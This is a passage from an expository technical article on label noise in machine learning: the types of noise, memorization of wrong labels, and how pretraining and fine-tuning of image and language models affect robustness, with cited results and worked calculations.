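# Label noise in large pretrained models and fine-tuned language models

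## What label noise is and how fine-tuning works

Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in a machine-learning model's training data. In supervised learning, a model receives pairs of an input and a label, such as a photograph and the word "cat" or a film review and the word "positive". It adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions match the labels. Most large datasets contain some wrong labels. Crowd workers click the wrong box, scraping programs treat captions as descriptions, and experts in fields such as astronomy or medical diagnosis make mistakes too. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) reports that an estimated 38.5% of the labels are wrong in Clothing1M, a set of a million shop photographs labelled from the surrounding text.

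Much of the research on label noise dealt with networks trained from random weights. Practitioners now often start with a model already trained on a very large general dataset and fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on a smaller dataset for their own task. The wrong labels are in this smaller dataset.

The noise rate, written η (eta), is the share of training examples whose label is wrong. Flaws in the input, such as blur in a photograph, do not count toward it. An example's clean label is its true label, and its noisy label is the one in the training set, whether or not it is correct.

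### Three kinds of wrong label

Researchers sort label noise by what the probability of an error depends on. Under symmetric noise it depends on nothing. Every label has the same probability η of being wrong, and every wrong class is equally likely, so with K classes each of the K − 1 wrong ones gets η/(K − 1). A transition matrix records this, with one row for each true class and one column for each label that may end up in the dataset. For three classes and η = 0.3:

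| True class | Label "cat" | Label "dog" | Label "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| dog | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| horse | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

Each row sums to 1, and the diagonal holds the probability that a label is right.

Class-conditional noise, which many papers call asymmetric, keeps the matrix but drops the equality. The probability of an error now depends on the true class, and on nothing else, so cats may turn into dogs far more often than into horses:

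| True class | Label "cat" | Label "dog" | Label "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| dog | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| horse | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

If the three classes are equally large, the noise rate here is (0.4 + 0.2 + 0)/3 = 0.2, and no horse has a wrong label. Experimenters often use a more extreme version, pair-flip noise, in which every mislabeled example of a class gets the label of one particular other class.

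In instance-dependent noise, the realistic kind, the probability of an error depends on the input itself. A husky in the snow is more likely to be labeled "wolf" than a poodle is, though both are dogs. No single matrix describes this noise, because each input has its own. Human annotators make such errors, and so do models that write labels. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs in ten and a hundred classes, and kept the workers' mistakes. Other studies imitate human error. *CleaR* (2024), a study of fine-tuning under label noise, trained a classifier on the clean data, then changed some labels to the class that the classifier ranked second. It changed labels more often where the top two classes were close, and scaled the changes to reach the intended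 noise rate.

Papers use different conventions for label noise, which makes them harder to compare. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, use "uniform" for symmetric noise, while Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, use it for any class-conditional noise and put the true class in the columns of the transition matrix. The appendix to *CleaR* sets the diagonal of the matrix to the noise rate p instead of 1 − p. This looks like a mistake, since a rate of 0.2 would then make 80% of the labels wrong. Some experiments select a share ρ of the examples and redraw their labels from all K classes, including the true one, so some of the redrawn labels are correct. The actual noise rate is then ρ(K − 1)/K, as Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) note in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What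 Statistical Complexity Tracks*. With ten classes, a nominal rate of 30% is an actual rate of 27%.

### A worked example

In a training set of 1,000 examples, with 100 in each of ten classes, 30% symmetric noise makes 300 labels wrong. In each class, 70 examples keep their true label, and the labels of the other 30 are spread evenly across the nine wrong classes, a little over three in each on average.

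Suppose 300 of 1,000 training labels are wrong. A model that has learned the true pattern perfectly predicts the true class for every example, so it matches 700 of the labels and has a training accuracy of 70%. A model that has memorized every label, including the wrong ones, has a training accuracy of 100%, so someone choosing by training accuracy alone would pick it.

Held-out data, which the model did not train on, is a better guide even if its labels contain the same noise. A model with true accuracy A can agree with a noisy label in two ways: both are right, or both are wrong in the same way. Under symmetric noise its score is therefore

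A(1 − η) + (1 − A) · η/(K − 1).

With symmetric noise at η = 0.3 and ten classes, a model that is truly 90% accurate scores 63.3% against the noisy labels, and one that is 80% accurate scores 56.7%. The noise lowers both scores but keeps their order. Toner and Storkey trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 36% symmetric noise, and its clean and noisy accuracies stayed almost exactly on the predicted line throughout training. They also proved that no other kind of noise guarantees the right order for every dataset and every set of models. In their counterexample, a dataset with 42% pair-flip noise, choosing the depth of a decision tree by noisy accuracy produced a tree 18% less accurate than the best one. When they trained a neural network on the same data, its clean and noisy accuracies peaked almost together, which they acknowledge their theory does not explain.

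### When the errors outnumber the truth

Symmetric noise can be very heavy before the truth disappears from the data. The true class stays the most frequent label of its own examples as long as

1 − η > η/(K − 1), which rearranges to η < (K − 1)/K.

The limit is 0.9 for ten classes and 0.5 for two. If the noise in the worked example rises to 80%, each class of 100 examples keeps 20 true labels and has about nine for each wrong class, so the true label is still clearly the most common. At 90%, all ten labels are equally frequent, so a learner can infer nothing from them.

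For class-conditional noise, the condition is that the diagonal entry in each row must exceed every other entry in that row. The second matrix above meets it, with 0.60 against 0.40 for cats. If the share of cats labeled "dog" rose to 0.55, a model trained on the data would learn to label cats as dogs, although the overall noise rate would be only 25%. For pair-flip noise, the limit is 0.5 regardless of the number of classes. The noise rate alone is a poor guide to whether the condition holds, or by how much. At 45% pair-flip noise, the true label leads its rival by 55 to 45, while at 45% symmetric noise over ten classes, it leads each rival by 55 to 5. If the noise is instance-dependent, the condition has to hold for every input. If annotators label a certain sort of wolf "dog" more often than "wolf", collecting more labels from them will not correct the error.

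Ghosh and colleagues proved that, when noise is below the limit, some loss functions have the same best classifier on symmetrically noisy data as on clean data. (A loss function measures how far predictions are from labels.) Mean absolute error is one of them. Their result for class-conditional noise also assumes that a perfect classifier exists, which they call restrictive. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) shows that, below the same limit, networks trained on the noisy labels without any remedy can reach the best possible accuracy. But this result holds only as the amount of training data approaches infinity, when every input has many near neighbours and the true class is the most common label among them. A real dataset may have only one example in some region of the input space, and if its label is wrong, there are no nearby examples to offset the error.

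Beyond the limit, accuracy can fall below chance. When Baygorrea and Gomes gave every MNIST training example a label drawn evenly from the nine wrong classes, a small network's test accuracy fell to 0.5%, compared with 10% for random guessing. The predictions still carried information about the true class, because a label that is always wrong rules one class out.

### Measuring memorization

A model memorizes a mislabelled training example when it predicts the wrong label because it trained on that example. Overall training accuracy doesn't separate memorization from ordinary learning, so researchers look at the mislabelled examples alone. They compute M, the share for which the model predicts the noisy label, and R, the share for which it predicts the true one. For the remaining examples, the model predicts some third class. Baygorrea and Gomes use this formulation, following Liu and colleagues.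 If, halfway through training, a model predicts the true class for 240 of 300 mislabelled examples and the noisy label for 15, then R is 80% and M is 5%.

M always includes some matches with the noisy label that don't come from memorization. A model that confuses cats with dogs will sometimes predict the noisy label of a mislabelled cat by accident, and an untrained model that guesses evenly among ten classes has an M of about 10%. Baygorrea and Gomes estimate this chance level from how often the model makes the same confusion across all examples of the class, and correct for it. Computing M or R also requires the clean labels, which is one reason why so many experiments use datasets where the experimenters inserted the errors themselves.

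Users care about accuracy on clean test data, meaning new examples with correct labels. When a model trains on noisy labels, this accuracy often rises to a maximum and then falls as the model starts to memorize the noisy labels. Peak accuracy is the maximum, and final accuracy is the value at the end of training. The gap between them can be very large. In one of Toner and Storkey's experiments, on MNIST with symmetric noise and cross-entropy loss, the network reached 34% after the full run and 88% with early stopping, which halts training once accuracy on held-out data no longer improves. There can also be no gap. Across their ten noisy datasets and six loss functions, early stopping on noisy held-out data beat training to the end in 75% of cases, but not in the other 25%.

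A method's peak test accuracy overstates how well it would do in practice, because finding the peak requires clean test labels, which people with noisy datasets rarely have. Liu and colleagues reported their own method's accuracy both ways. On CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise, it reached 91.1% when they selected the model using a held-out part of the training set, and 93.3% at its best point during training. A rival method had published a peak accuracy of 93.2%, so Liu and colleagues' method came out ahead only when its own peak was used. Early stopping may often work without clean labels, though, since in 93% of Toner and Storkey's settings a noisy validation set did as well as a clean one, within the spread of repeated runs.

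### Clean patterns first, errors later

The modern discussion starts with Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced all the labels of CIFAR-10 with random ones and trained ordinary image networks on the result. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million weights for 50,000 images, reached 100% training accuracy and 9.78% test accuracy, which is chance level. When they corrupted only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every one, and test error rose steadily with the noise. The size and design of these networks therefore don't prevent them from memorizing wrong labels, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still examines why they do well on real data anyway. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) put random labels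 on 20% to 80% of the MNIST or CIFAR-10 training set. Validation accuracy peaked before the network had fitted all its training labels, and fell as it fitted the rest. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-34, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. For many of the mislabelled examples, the network first predicted the true class and only later switched to the wrong label. The first phase is now called early learning.

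Liu and colleagues also explained why models learn the correct labels before fitting the wrong ones. In training with cross-entropy, each example affects the weights in proportion to the gap between the model's predicted probabilities and the label. At the start the gap is about the same for every example, so the 700 correct labels in the worked example, which push the weights in a consistent direction, outweigh the 300 scattered wrong ones. Once the model gives the true class a probability of, say, 0.99 everywhere, each correct example has a gap of only 0.01, while each wrong one has a gap close to 0.99. The totals are then about 7 for the correct labels and 297 for the wrong ones, so the wrong labels dominate training and a flexible enough model fits them one by one. Liu and colleagues proved that this happens even in a linear classifier that separates two clouds of points, provided there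 are nearly as many dimensions as examples, so it is not specific to deep networks. Mislabelled examples have a high loss during early learning, so many later methods, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trace in *ChronoSelect*, treat low-loss examples as probably clean.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

The networks in those experiments had to learn what a cat looks like and which labels were correct at the same time, from the same noisy data. Pretraining, the first training of a model on a large general dataset, separates the two. A language model learns to predict words across a huge body of text, and an image model may learn to classify a million photographs. The pretrained model computes a list of numbers for each input, called features, and inputs with similar content tend to get similar numbers. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller dataset for one task, usually with small steps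 and few epochs. It is a separate question whether pretrained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, go through the same phases of early learning and memorization.

With language models, a label can be a class, the text of an answer, a judgment of which of two answers is better, or a score, and any of these can be wrong.

Fine-tuning methods differ in which weights they can change. A linear probe freezes the pretrained model and trains only a linear classifier on its features. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the pretrained weights frozen and trains a small update that the model adds to them. The update is called low-rank because it is the product of two thin matrices, which together have far fewer trainable parameters than the weights they modify. A wrong label can therefore distort only the classifier in a linear probe,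 but it can affect every layer in full fine-tuning. With LoRA, it can affect every layer that has an update, though the update's rank limits the changes it can cause.

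## What pretraining changes when labels are wrong

A pretrained network depends less on noisy labels because it does not have to learn its features from them. Researchers measure how much this helps by training a pretrained network and a randomly initialized one on the same noisy labels.

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) made the first systematic comparison of pretraining and training from scratch with noisy labels, in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*. They were responding to He and colleagues (2018), who argued that pretraining on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, mostly saves time, because a network trained from scratch catches up if it trains for long enough. With noisy labels, longer training doesn't help, because the network memorizes more of the errors.

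### Pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch

Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained a Wide ResNet on ImageNet photographs shrunk to the size of CIFAR images. They then fine-tuned all of its weights on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 at eleven corruption strengths, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At strength s, they replaced a fraction s of the labels with labels drawn uniformly at random from all the classes. They reported the area under the curve of test error against strength, which is roughly the average error over the whole range. Even a learner that made no test errors up to strength 0.9 would get about 4.5 on CIFAR-10, because at strength 1 the labels carry no information and it could only guess.

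| Area under the error curve (lower is better) | No correction | Forward correction | Gold Loss Correction, 5% trusted labels | Gold Loss Correction, 10% trusted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 28.7 | 25.5 | 14.0 | 11.5 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 15.9 | 15.7 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-100, from scratch | 55.4 | 52.6 | 46.8 | 38.9 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 39.1 | 42.8 | 33.7 | 28.4 |

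Forward correction estimates the transition matrix from the noisy data and trains a classifier that accounts for it. Pretraining without correction did better than training from scratch with forward correction. Gold Loss Correction estimates the matrix using a small set of examples with trusted labels, and it combines well with pretraining. On CIFAR-10, a pretrained network with 5% trusted labels beat a network trained from scratch with twice as many (7.2 against 11.5, where lower is better). Forward correction didn't combine well with pretraining, and on CIFAR-100 the pretrained network did worse with it than without it.

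ImageNet contains many of the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, so the pretrained network might already have learned to recognize them. Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 related classes from ImageNet and pretrained again, and the area was 14.5, slightly better than before. A more serious problem is that the networks trained from scratch ran for 100 epochs (full passes through the data), while the uncorrected pretrained networks ran for 10, with a learning rate a hundred times smaller. Some of the pretrained networks' advantage may therefore come from stopping before they memorized the errors, and this experiment can't show how much.

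All these errors were random. Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021), in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, simulated more human-like errors. They trained a varied set of "rater" models on one half of a dataset with clean labels and had them label the other half. For each image they kept the label of one randomly chosen rater, so hard images were more likely to get a wrong label. They then compared these labels with a set of about 50 human labels per CIFAR-10 image, after raising the human error rate to match. At 13% errors, the rater labels were slightly closer to the human ones than symmetric noise was, with distances of 0.180 and 0.207 on a scale where 0 means identical label distributions and 1 means no overlap.

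Networks pretrained on ImageNet were more accurate than networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on a set of cat and dog photographs, and they generally lost accuracy more slowly as the raters made more errors. Pretraining did not improve accuracy at all on PatchCamelyon, which consists of microscope images of lymph node tissue. Gu and colleagues attribute this to how little these images resemble ImageNet photographs.

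### Pretraining without labels

ImageNet pretraining brings in outside images and outside labels. Szczeinca, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025), in *Pre-Train To Gain*, used neither. They pretrained on the images of the noisy dataset itself and ignored the labels. Their main method, SimCLR, makes two altered copies of each image by cropping, recolouring and blurring it. It trains the network to give the two copies similar features and to give different images different features. Wrong labels can't affect this stage. The network then trained on the noisy labels for 10 epochs, as did an identical network with random weights. These are the test accuracies on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, averaged over five runs of a ResNet-18:

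| Noise rate | From scratch | ImageNet weights | SimCLR on the same images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.3% | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| 20% | 80.4% | 87.3% | 86.5% |
| 40% | 73.0% | 81.9% | 82.8% |
| 60% | 59.5% | 74.0% | 77.5% |
| 80% | 27.3% | 33.7% | 57.2% |

Pretraining with SimCLR beats training from scratch by 5 points on clean labels and by 30 points at 80% noise. Szczeinca and colleagues report a 14.5-point advantage for ImageNet weights over training from scratch at 60% noise, although they write that the weights give "little to no advantage" as noise increases. The advantage is doubtful only at 80% noise, where the 6-point lead is smaller than the spread between runs.

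SimCLR pretraining helped less when the label errors were human. In the noisiest sets of CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which were labeled by Mechanical Turk workers, about 40% of the labels are wrong. Pretraining added 6.0 points on CIFAR-10N and 3.7 on CIFAR-100N, compared with 9.8 and 9.0 points under 40% symmetric noise. The human-error test used 50 epochs of pretraining instead of 100, but Szczeinca and colleagues had found that most of the benefit arrives by epoch 50, so the kind of error is probably the main reason for the smaller gains.

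They also ran a longer test, training both networks for 100 epochs on CIFAR-100 with 60% label noise, which helps with the doubt about training length in the 2019 study. The network trained from scratch took longer to reach its peak accuracy and then declined sharply, while the pretrained one reached a higher peak and declined more slowly. So the advantage of pretraining is more than a shorter exposure to the errors, though the pretrained network still starts to memorize them.

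Pretraining on the dataset's own images works best when there are a lot of them. On Clothing1M, 20 epochs of SimCLR were enough to beat ImageNet weights. On an image segmentation task with only about 1,500 training images, ImageNet weights were far better than SimCLR alone, and ImageNet weights followed by SimCLR were best. On EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset, Szczeinca and colleagues also tried DINOv2, which Meta pretrained without labels on a huge collection of natural images. At 40% noise, training from scratch reached 83.2%, fine-tuning from DINOv2 reached 92.9%, and pretraining on the satellite images with the best of seven label-free methods reached 96.2%. They describe the fine-tuning in this experiment as running "on the test set", which is probably a wording mistake but makes the EuroSAT numbers less certain.

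### Better features are not always more robust

The starting weights that are best on clean labels may not be best on noisy ones. Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, compared vision transformers that started from supervised ImageNet weights, DINOv2 weights, or weights from its successor, DINOv3. None of the three was pretrained on medical images. After adding symmetric noise to the training labels, the researchers fine-tuned each network on 15,000 chest X-rays that radiologists had labelled with eleven categories.

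They measured AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random image with a finding than to a random image without it. Guessing gets 50%. On clean labels, DINOv3 scored highest at 90.3%, followed by DINOv2 at 89.0% and ImageNet at 86.4%. DINOv3 fell to 84.7% at 10% noise, 84.6% at 20%, 78.9% at 30% and 77.9% at 40%. At 40% noise it was last, behind ImageNet at 80.7% and DINOv2 at 80.3%.

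I would be wary of this ranking at 40%.

DINOv3 led ImageNet by 7.3 points at 20% noise, which puts ImageNet at about 77.3%, lower than its 80.7% at 40% noise. More noise shouldn't help, so the scores probably vary by several points between training runs, and the published error bars don't capture that because they come from resampling. Atelectasis (the collapse of part of a lung) accounts for about 3 of the 6.8 points by which DINOv3's average fell further than ImageNet's, since DINOv3 lost 33.9 points on that finding and ImageNet lost 1.2. The experiment had no network trained from scratch, so it compares kinds of pretraining but can't show whether pretraining helps. It does give a reason not to choose starting weights by their clean-label score when the labels are noisy.

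### Why good features help: an idealized model

A simplified calculation shows how features can protect a classifier from random errors. It is an idealization, and real networks are more complicated. Suppose there are two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and the pretrained network turns each input into a list of d features:

x = yμ + σz.

Here μ is the direction that separates the classes, σ is the random spread, and z is a list of d independent standard normal numbers. Pretraining quality enters only through the signal strength s = ‖μ‖/σ, which is large when the classes are far apart compared with the spread.

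The classifier is the average of label times feature over the n training examples, and it predicts the class of a new input from the sign of its product with that average. An example with a correct label contributes +μ to the average, and one with a flipped label contributes −μ. With a noise rate of η, the signal in the average is therefore

(1 − η)μ − ημ = (1 − 2η)μ.

The flips make the signal shorter but leave its direction unchanged. They don't increase the random part of the average either, because a normal number with its sign flipped is still a normal number. That part has a length of about σ√(d/n), and it is what pulls the classifier away from the right direction. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the accuracy on new clean examples is approximately

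Φ( s · (1 − 2η)s / √((1 − 2η)²s² + d/n) ).

With 100 features and 1,000 training examples, d/n is 0.1, which gives:

| Features | No noise | η = 0.3 | η = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (s = 2) | 97.6% | 96.9% | 85.7% |
| Weak (s = 0.5) | 66.4% | 60.5% | 53.1% |

At 30% noise, the classifier loses less than one point with strong features and about six with weak ones. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by (1 − 2η) shows that the noise has exactly the same effect as cutting the number of examples from n to n(1 − 2η)², so 1,000 examples with 30% random errors are as useful as 160 clean ones. That is plenty if strong features put the classes far apart, but too few if weak features leave them overlapping heavily. Near 50% noise, even strong features stop helping because almost no signal is left.

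This fits the experiments in which pretraining helped more as random noise increased. It also fits the results on PatchCamelyon, where ImageNet features probably separate the classes no better than features learned from scratch. Szczeinca and colleagues measured the silhouette score of the features in their fine-tuned networks, which is higher when classes are more compact and better separated. At 60% noise, the score was 0.265 after SimCLR pretraining, 0.134 with ImageNet weights and 0.076 from scratch, and the accuracies ranked in the same order.

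The model can't explain the chest X-ray result. For the same d and n, it predicts that stronger features perform better at every noise rate below 50%, so DINOv3 could never do worse. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the model keeps the features fixed, while full fine-tuning can change them to fit the wrong labels. An average over many examples also can't memorize individual labels the way a flexible network can.

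The most important omission is errors that depend on the input. If annotators label huskies in the snow as wolves, the average gains a component that points toward snow, so the wrong labels change the classifier's direction as well as weakening the signal. Strong features don't prevent this, since they may represent snow well. This may be why SimCLR pretraining helped less with human errors.

### Wrong labels in the pretraining data

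Pretraining datasets contain errors too. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) pretrained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels flipped at random. They also pretrained networks on images and their captions, swapping captions between images to create errors at the same rates. They then froze each network and trained linear probes on other datasets.

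They tested the probes in two ways. The in-domain test used 14 datasets, including flowers, cars and satellite images, with training and test images from the same source. In the out-of-domain test, a probe trained on one style of image, such as photographs, classified others, such as sketches. Average in-domain accuracy rose with 5% or 10% noise in the pretraining labels and fell with more. Out-of-domain accuracy was already lower at 5% noise and kept falling as noise increased. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet fell at every step, from 80.0% with no added noise to 78.6% at 10% and 73.1% at 30%, so the in-domain gain would not have shown up in ImageNet accuracy.

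Chen and colleagues looked for the cause in the singular values of the features, which measure how much the features vary along each of several independent directions. If pᵢ is the i-th singular value's share of their sum, the entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ is high when the variation is spread over many directions. Noise in pretraining increased this entropy. They suggest that a little noise makes the network use more directions, which gives a linear probe more features to use, but that with more noise the additional directions mostly encode the errors. Noise also reduced the share of the largest singular value, and this reduction was associated with worse out-of-domain accuracy.

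These are correlations, but Chen and colleagues also ran an intervention. They added a small trainable network on top of the frozen features, with penalties that keep its output close to the original features, reduce overlap between features and increase the largest singular value's share. With this addition, the network pretrained on clean labels became the best in-domain. The benefit of slightly noisy pretraining therefore seems to be a kind of regularization that can be achieved in other ways, so I see no reason to add label errors on purpose.

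The size of the effect depends on how many weights fine-tuning can change. The same group's *Learning with Noisy Foundation Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern with a vision transformer, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, but the differences between clean and noisy pretraining shrank as more weights could change. They almost disappeared for the fully fine-tuned ResNet-50 but remained substantial for the vision transformer. The gains from slight noise were also very small in object detection, where Faster R-CNN had an average precision of 38.5 with clean pretraining, 38.6 with 5% or 10% noise, and 37.9 with 30%.

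## When fine-tuned models memorize wrong labels, and where they store them

Pretrained image networks and language models both still start to memorize wrong labels if fine-tuning goes on long enough. But language models can train for several epochs after learning the general pattern before they memorize the errors. The longer this interval is, the less carefully a practitioner has to choose when to stop.

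### Three phases of fine-tuning

The standard description comes from Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned BERT-base, a 12-layer language model from Google, on named entity recognition, the task of marking the words in a sentence that name a person, organization, place or other entity. They used CoNLL03, a standard dataset of news text, and randomly permuted between 0% and 50% of the training labels before training. They scored the model by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the entities it marks that are correct) and recall (the share of the true entities that it finds).

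Tänzer and colleagues divided BERT's training on noisy labels into three phases. During fitting, the training and validation scores rose quickly together. During settling, both levelled off. During memorization, the training score climbed again while the validation score fell. Settling was shorter with more noise, but at every noise level BERT learned no new training examples in the third and fourth epochs. During settling, its predictions for the mislabelled words matched the wrong labels less often than random guesses would, because it was predicting the true ones. Later, the match with the wrong labels rose in steps. The errors shared no pattern, so the model could fit them only by seeing the same examples repeatedly.

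Stopping somewhere in the plateau made the noise cheap. With 30% of the labels permuted, validation performance was only 0.9% lower than with clean labels. The mislabelled examples also had visibly higher losses than the rest. After four epochs, a simple threshold that split the losses into two groups found the wrong labels with an F1 of 94.0% at 10% noise and 97.9% at 50%. (The text beside these figures gives 90–91%, so "above 90%" is the safe reading.)

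Tänzer and colleagues attribute the plateau mostly to pretraining. A BERT with random starting weights had no plateau, and its fit to the wrong labels improved from the start of training. RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two later models of the same family, went through the same three phases as BERT. Pretraining also made learning more stable. The pretrained BERT later misclassified about 3% of the CoNLL03 training examples it had once classified correctly, compared with 10% for the randomly initialized BERT and 78% for an older recurrent network.

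An image network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on noisy CIFAR-10 showed no plateau either. Its training score kept rising while its validation score stalled or fell. Tänzer and colleagues take this as evidence of a difference between language models and models pretrained on other kinds of data, but the comparison is loose because the image network differed from BERT in architecture, task and type of pretraining, and was trained with optimizer settings chosen for BERT.

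The gap between early learning and memorization also appears in networks trained from scratch. Baygorrea and Gomes found that at epoch 5 their small networks predicted the true class for 96% of the mislabelled examples at a nominal noise rate of 20%, and for 83% at a nominal 80%. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, and memorization began around epochs 10 to 12. Pretraining probably makes the gap longer and flatter.

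### Which labels a network learns first

Arithmetic is useful for studying the order of learning because every question has one right answer, and a wrong answer can't follow from the rule. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add two four-digit numbers. They labeled 5% of the 40,000 training sums with wrong answers in which every digit differed from the true result.

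For these 2,000 sums they tracked how often the model gave the wrong answer from the training set and how often it gave the right one, which it had never seen. By step 4,000 it gave the right answer almost every time. After step 5,000, or about 250 passes through the data, it began to give the memorized wrong answers instead. By the end of training it reproduced nearly all the wrong answers but still solved nearly all new sums correctly. On a second task, with questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", the model also learned to give the right answers before it memorized the wrong ones, although its accuracy on the mislabelled questions peaked below 100%.

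Du and colleagues trained these models from scratch so that they wouldn't already know any arithmetic. The experiment therefore shows that the order can arise without pretraining, but not how pretraining affects it. The researchers also don't claim that the order is universal. In grokking, a known counterexample, a network memorizes its training set long before it learns the underlying rule.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, report the opposite order. They trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 113), using half of the 12,769 possible pairs and replacing some answers with random wrong ones. Early in training, accuracy on the wrong labels rose before accuracy on the correct ones. This happened with several optimizers, and the lead was larger when there were fewer wrong labels.

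They explain it with gradients, which give the direction in which a change of the weights affects the loss most. Let G_c be the sum of the gradients over the N_c correctly labelled examples, and G_n the sum over the N_n mislabelled ones. Liu and Lu used full-batch training, in which every update uses all the training examples, so each step goes against G_c + G_n. For a small step, the average drop in loss per example is proportional to

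s_c = G_c · (G_c + G_n) / N_c for the correct labels, and

s_n = G_n · (G_c + G_n) / N_n for the wrong ones.

They found that at the start of training G_c · G_n was negative, so the two groups partly opposed each other. But s_c and s_n were both positive, so both groups' losses were falling. They argue that because N_n is small, each mislabelled example can get a stronger push than each correct one.

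Group size alone can't explain this, though. Suppose there are 950 correct and 50 wrong labels, all the individual gradients have length 1, and within each group they point in unrelated directions. The squared length of each sum is then about equal to the number of examples in it. If G_c · G_n is −20, s_c is (950 − 20)/950 = 0.98 and s_n is (50 − 20)/50 = 0.6, so the conflict slows the smaller group more. s_n exceeds s_c only if the wrong labels' gradients are longer or reinforce one another more. If the squared length of G_n were 100 instead of 50, s_n would be 1.6. This argument shows how s_n could be larger, but it doesn't explain why the wrong labels' gradients should add up in this way.

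Liu and Lu also looked for the effect outside arithmetic, by training a three-layer network on MNIST digits with full batches and 5% label noise. After the first epoch, its predictions matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and only 2.86% of the correct ones, which they interpreted as an early lead for the wrong labels. But the network hadn't yet learned anything useful, and it would match some wrong labels by chance. If it predicts the true digit for a share A of the images, and each wrong label is chosen at random from the other nine digits, it matches a share (1 − A)/9 of the wrong labels without memorizing any.

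| Noise rate | Epoch | Match with correct labels | Match with wrong labels | Chance match, (1 − A)/9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 2.86% | 10.87% | 10.79% |
| 5% | 2 | 46.29% | 6.47% | 5.97% |
| 20% | 1 | 2.89% | 10.75% | 10.79% |
| 20% | 2 | 48.09% | 5.71% | 5.77% |

The last column, calculated from the third, differs from the measured matches by at most half a percentage point, which is about one standard error if the 5% case had 3,000 mislabelled images. So the MNIST experiment shows that the network's accuracy was below chance after its first update, but it is not evidence that networks memorize wrong labels first.

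The result on modular addition is more solid because the networks went on to fit the wrong labels. Liu and Lu think that batch size explains why others see the usual order. With full batches, every update pushes the model toward the same wrong labels. With small batches, each update uses different wrong labels, and learning to fit those in one batch doesn't help the model fit those in the next. This is plausible, but they don't report a small-batch run to test it.

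The task probably also matters. Their networks fitted the whole training set quickly and learned to add only much later, as in grokking. When the wrong labels were ahead, the networks were memorizing the correct answers too, and had not yet learned a general pattern that would slow the memorizing of errors. Du and colleagues' transformers learned the rule first. Fine-tuning a pretrained model normally uses small batches, and the pretrained features make the general pattern quick to learn, so fine-tuned models should usually learn the pattern before they memorize wrong labels.

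### Copying text is another matter

In research on language models, memorization can also mean the ability to reproduce training text word for word. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, studied this in models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model for up to eight epochs on at most 5,000 examples. They then prompted it with 12 to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a training example and checked whether it produced exactly the next 20.

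The share of examples that the models could copy rose sharply in the first few epochs, often well before validation or task performance peaked. Without countermeasures, it reached 12.2% for Pythia 2.8B, 21.8% for Pythia 12B and 25.7% for Llama 3 70B.

This is consistent with the plateau that Tänzer and colleagues found, since the copied text need not contain errors. A cat labelled "dog" conflicts with thousands of cats labelled "cat", but no such majority conflicts with the exact wording of one news summary, which may be why a model can learn that wording early. However, none of these studies measured both kinds of memorization in the same run.

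### Where the wrong labels are stored

A transformer processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer passes on an updated list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state. If the last few layers held the memorized errors, someone could replace those layers and keep the rest. Much of the research on image networks suggested that general features are in the early layers and memorized examples are in the late ones.

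Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, studied how models memorize wrong labels on 12 text classification tasks, including sentiment, topic, hate speech and whether one sentence follows from another. They changed 15% of the training labels at random and fine-tuned four pretrained 12-layer models, including BERT, for 50 epochs, until the models had memorized the wrong labels. They also fine-tuned a second copy of each model on the original labels, with the same data order.

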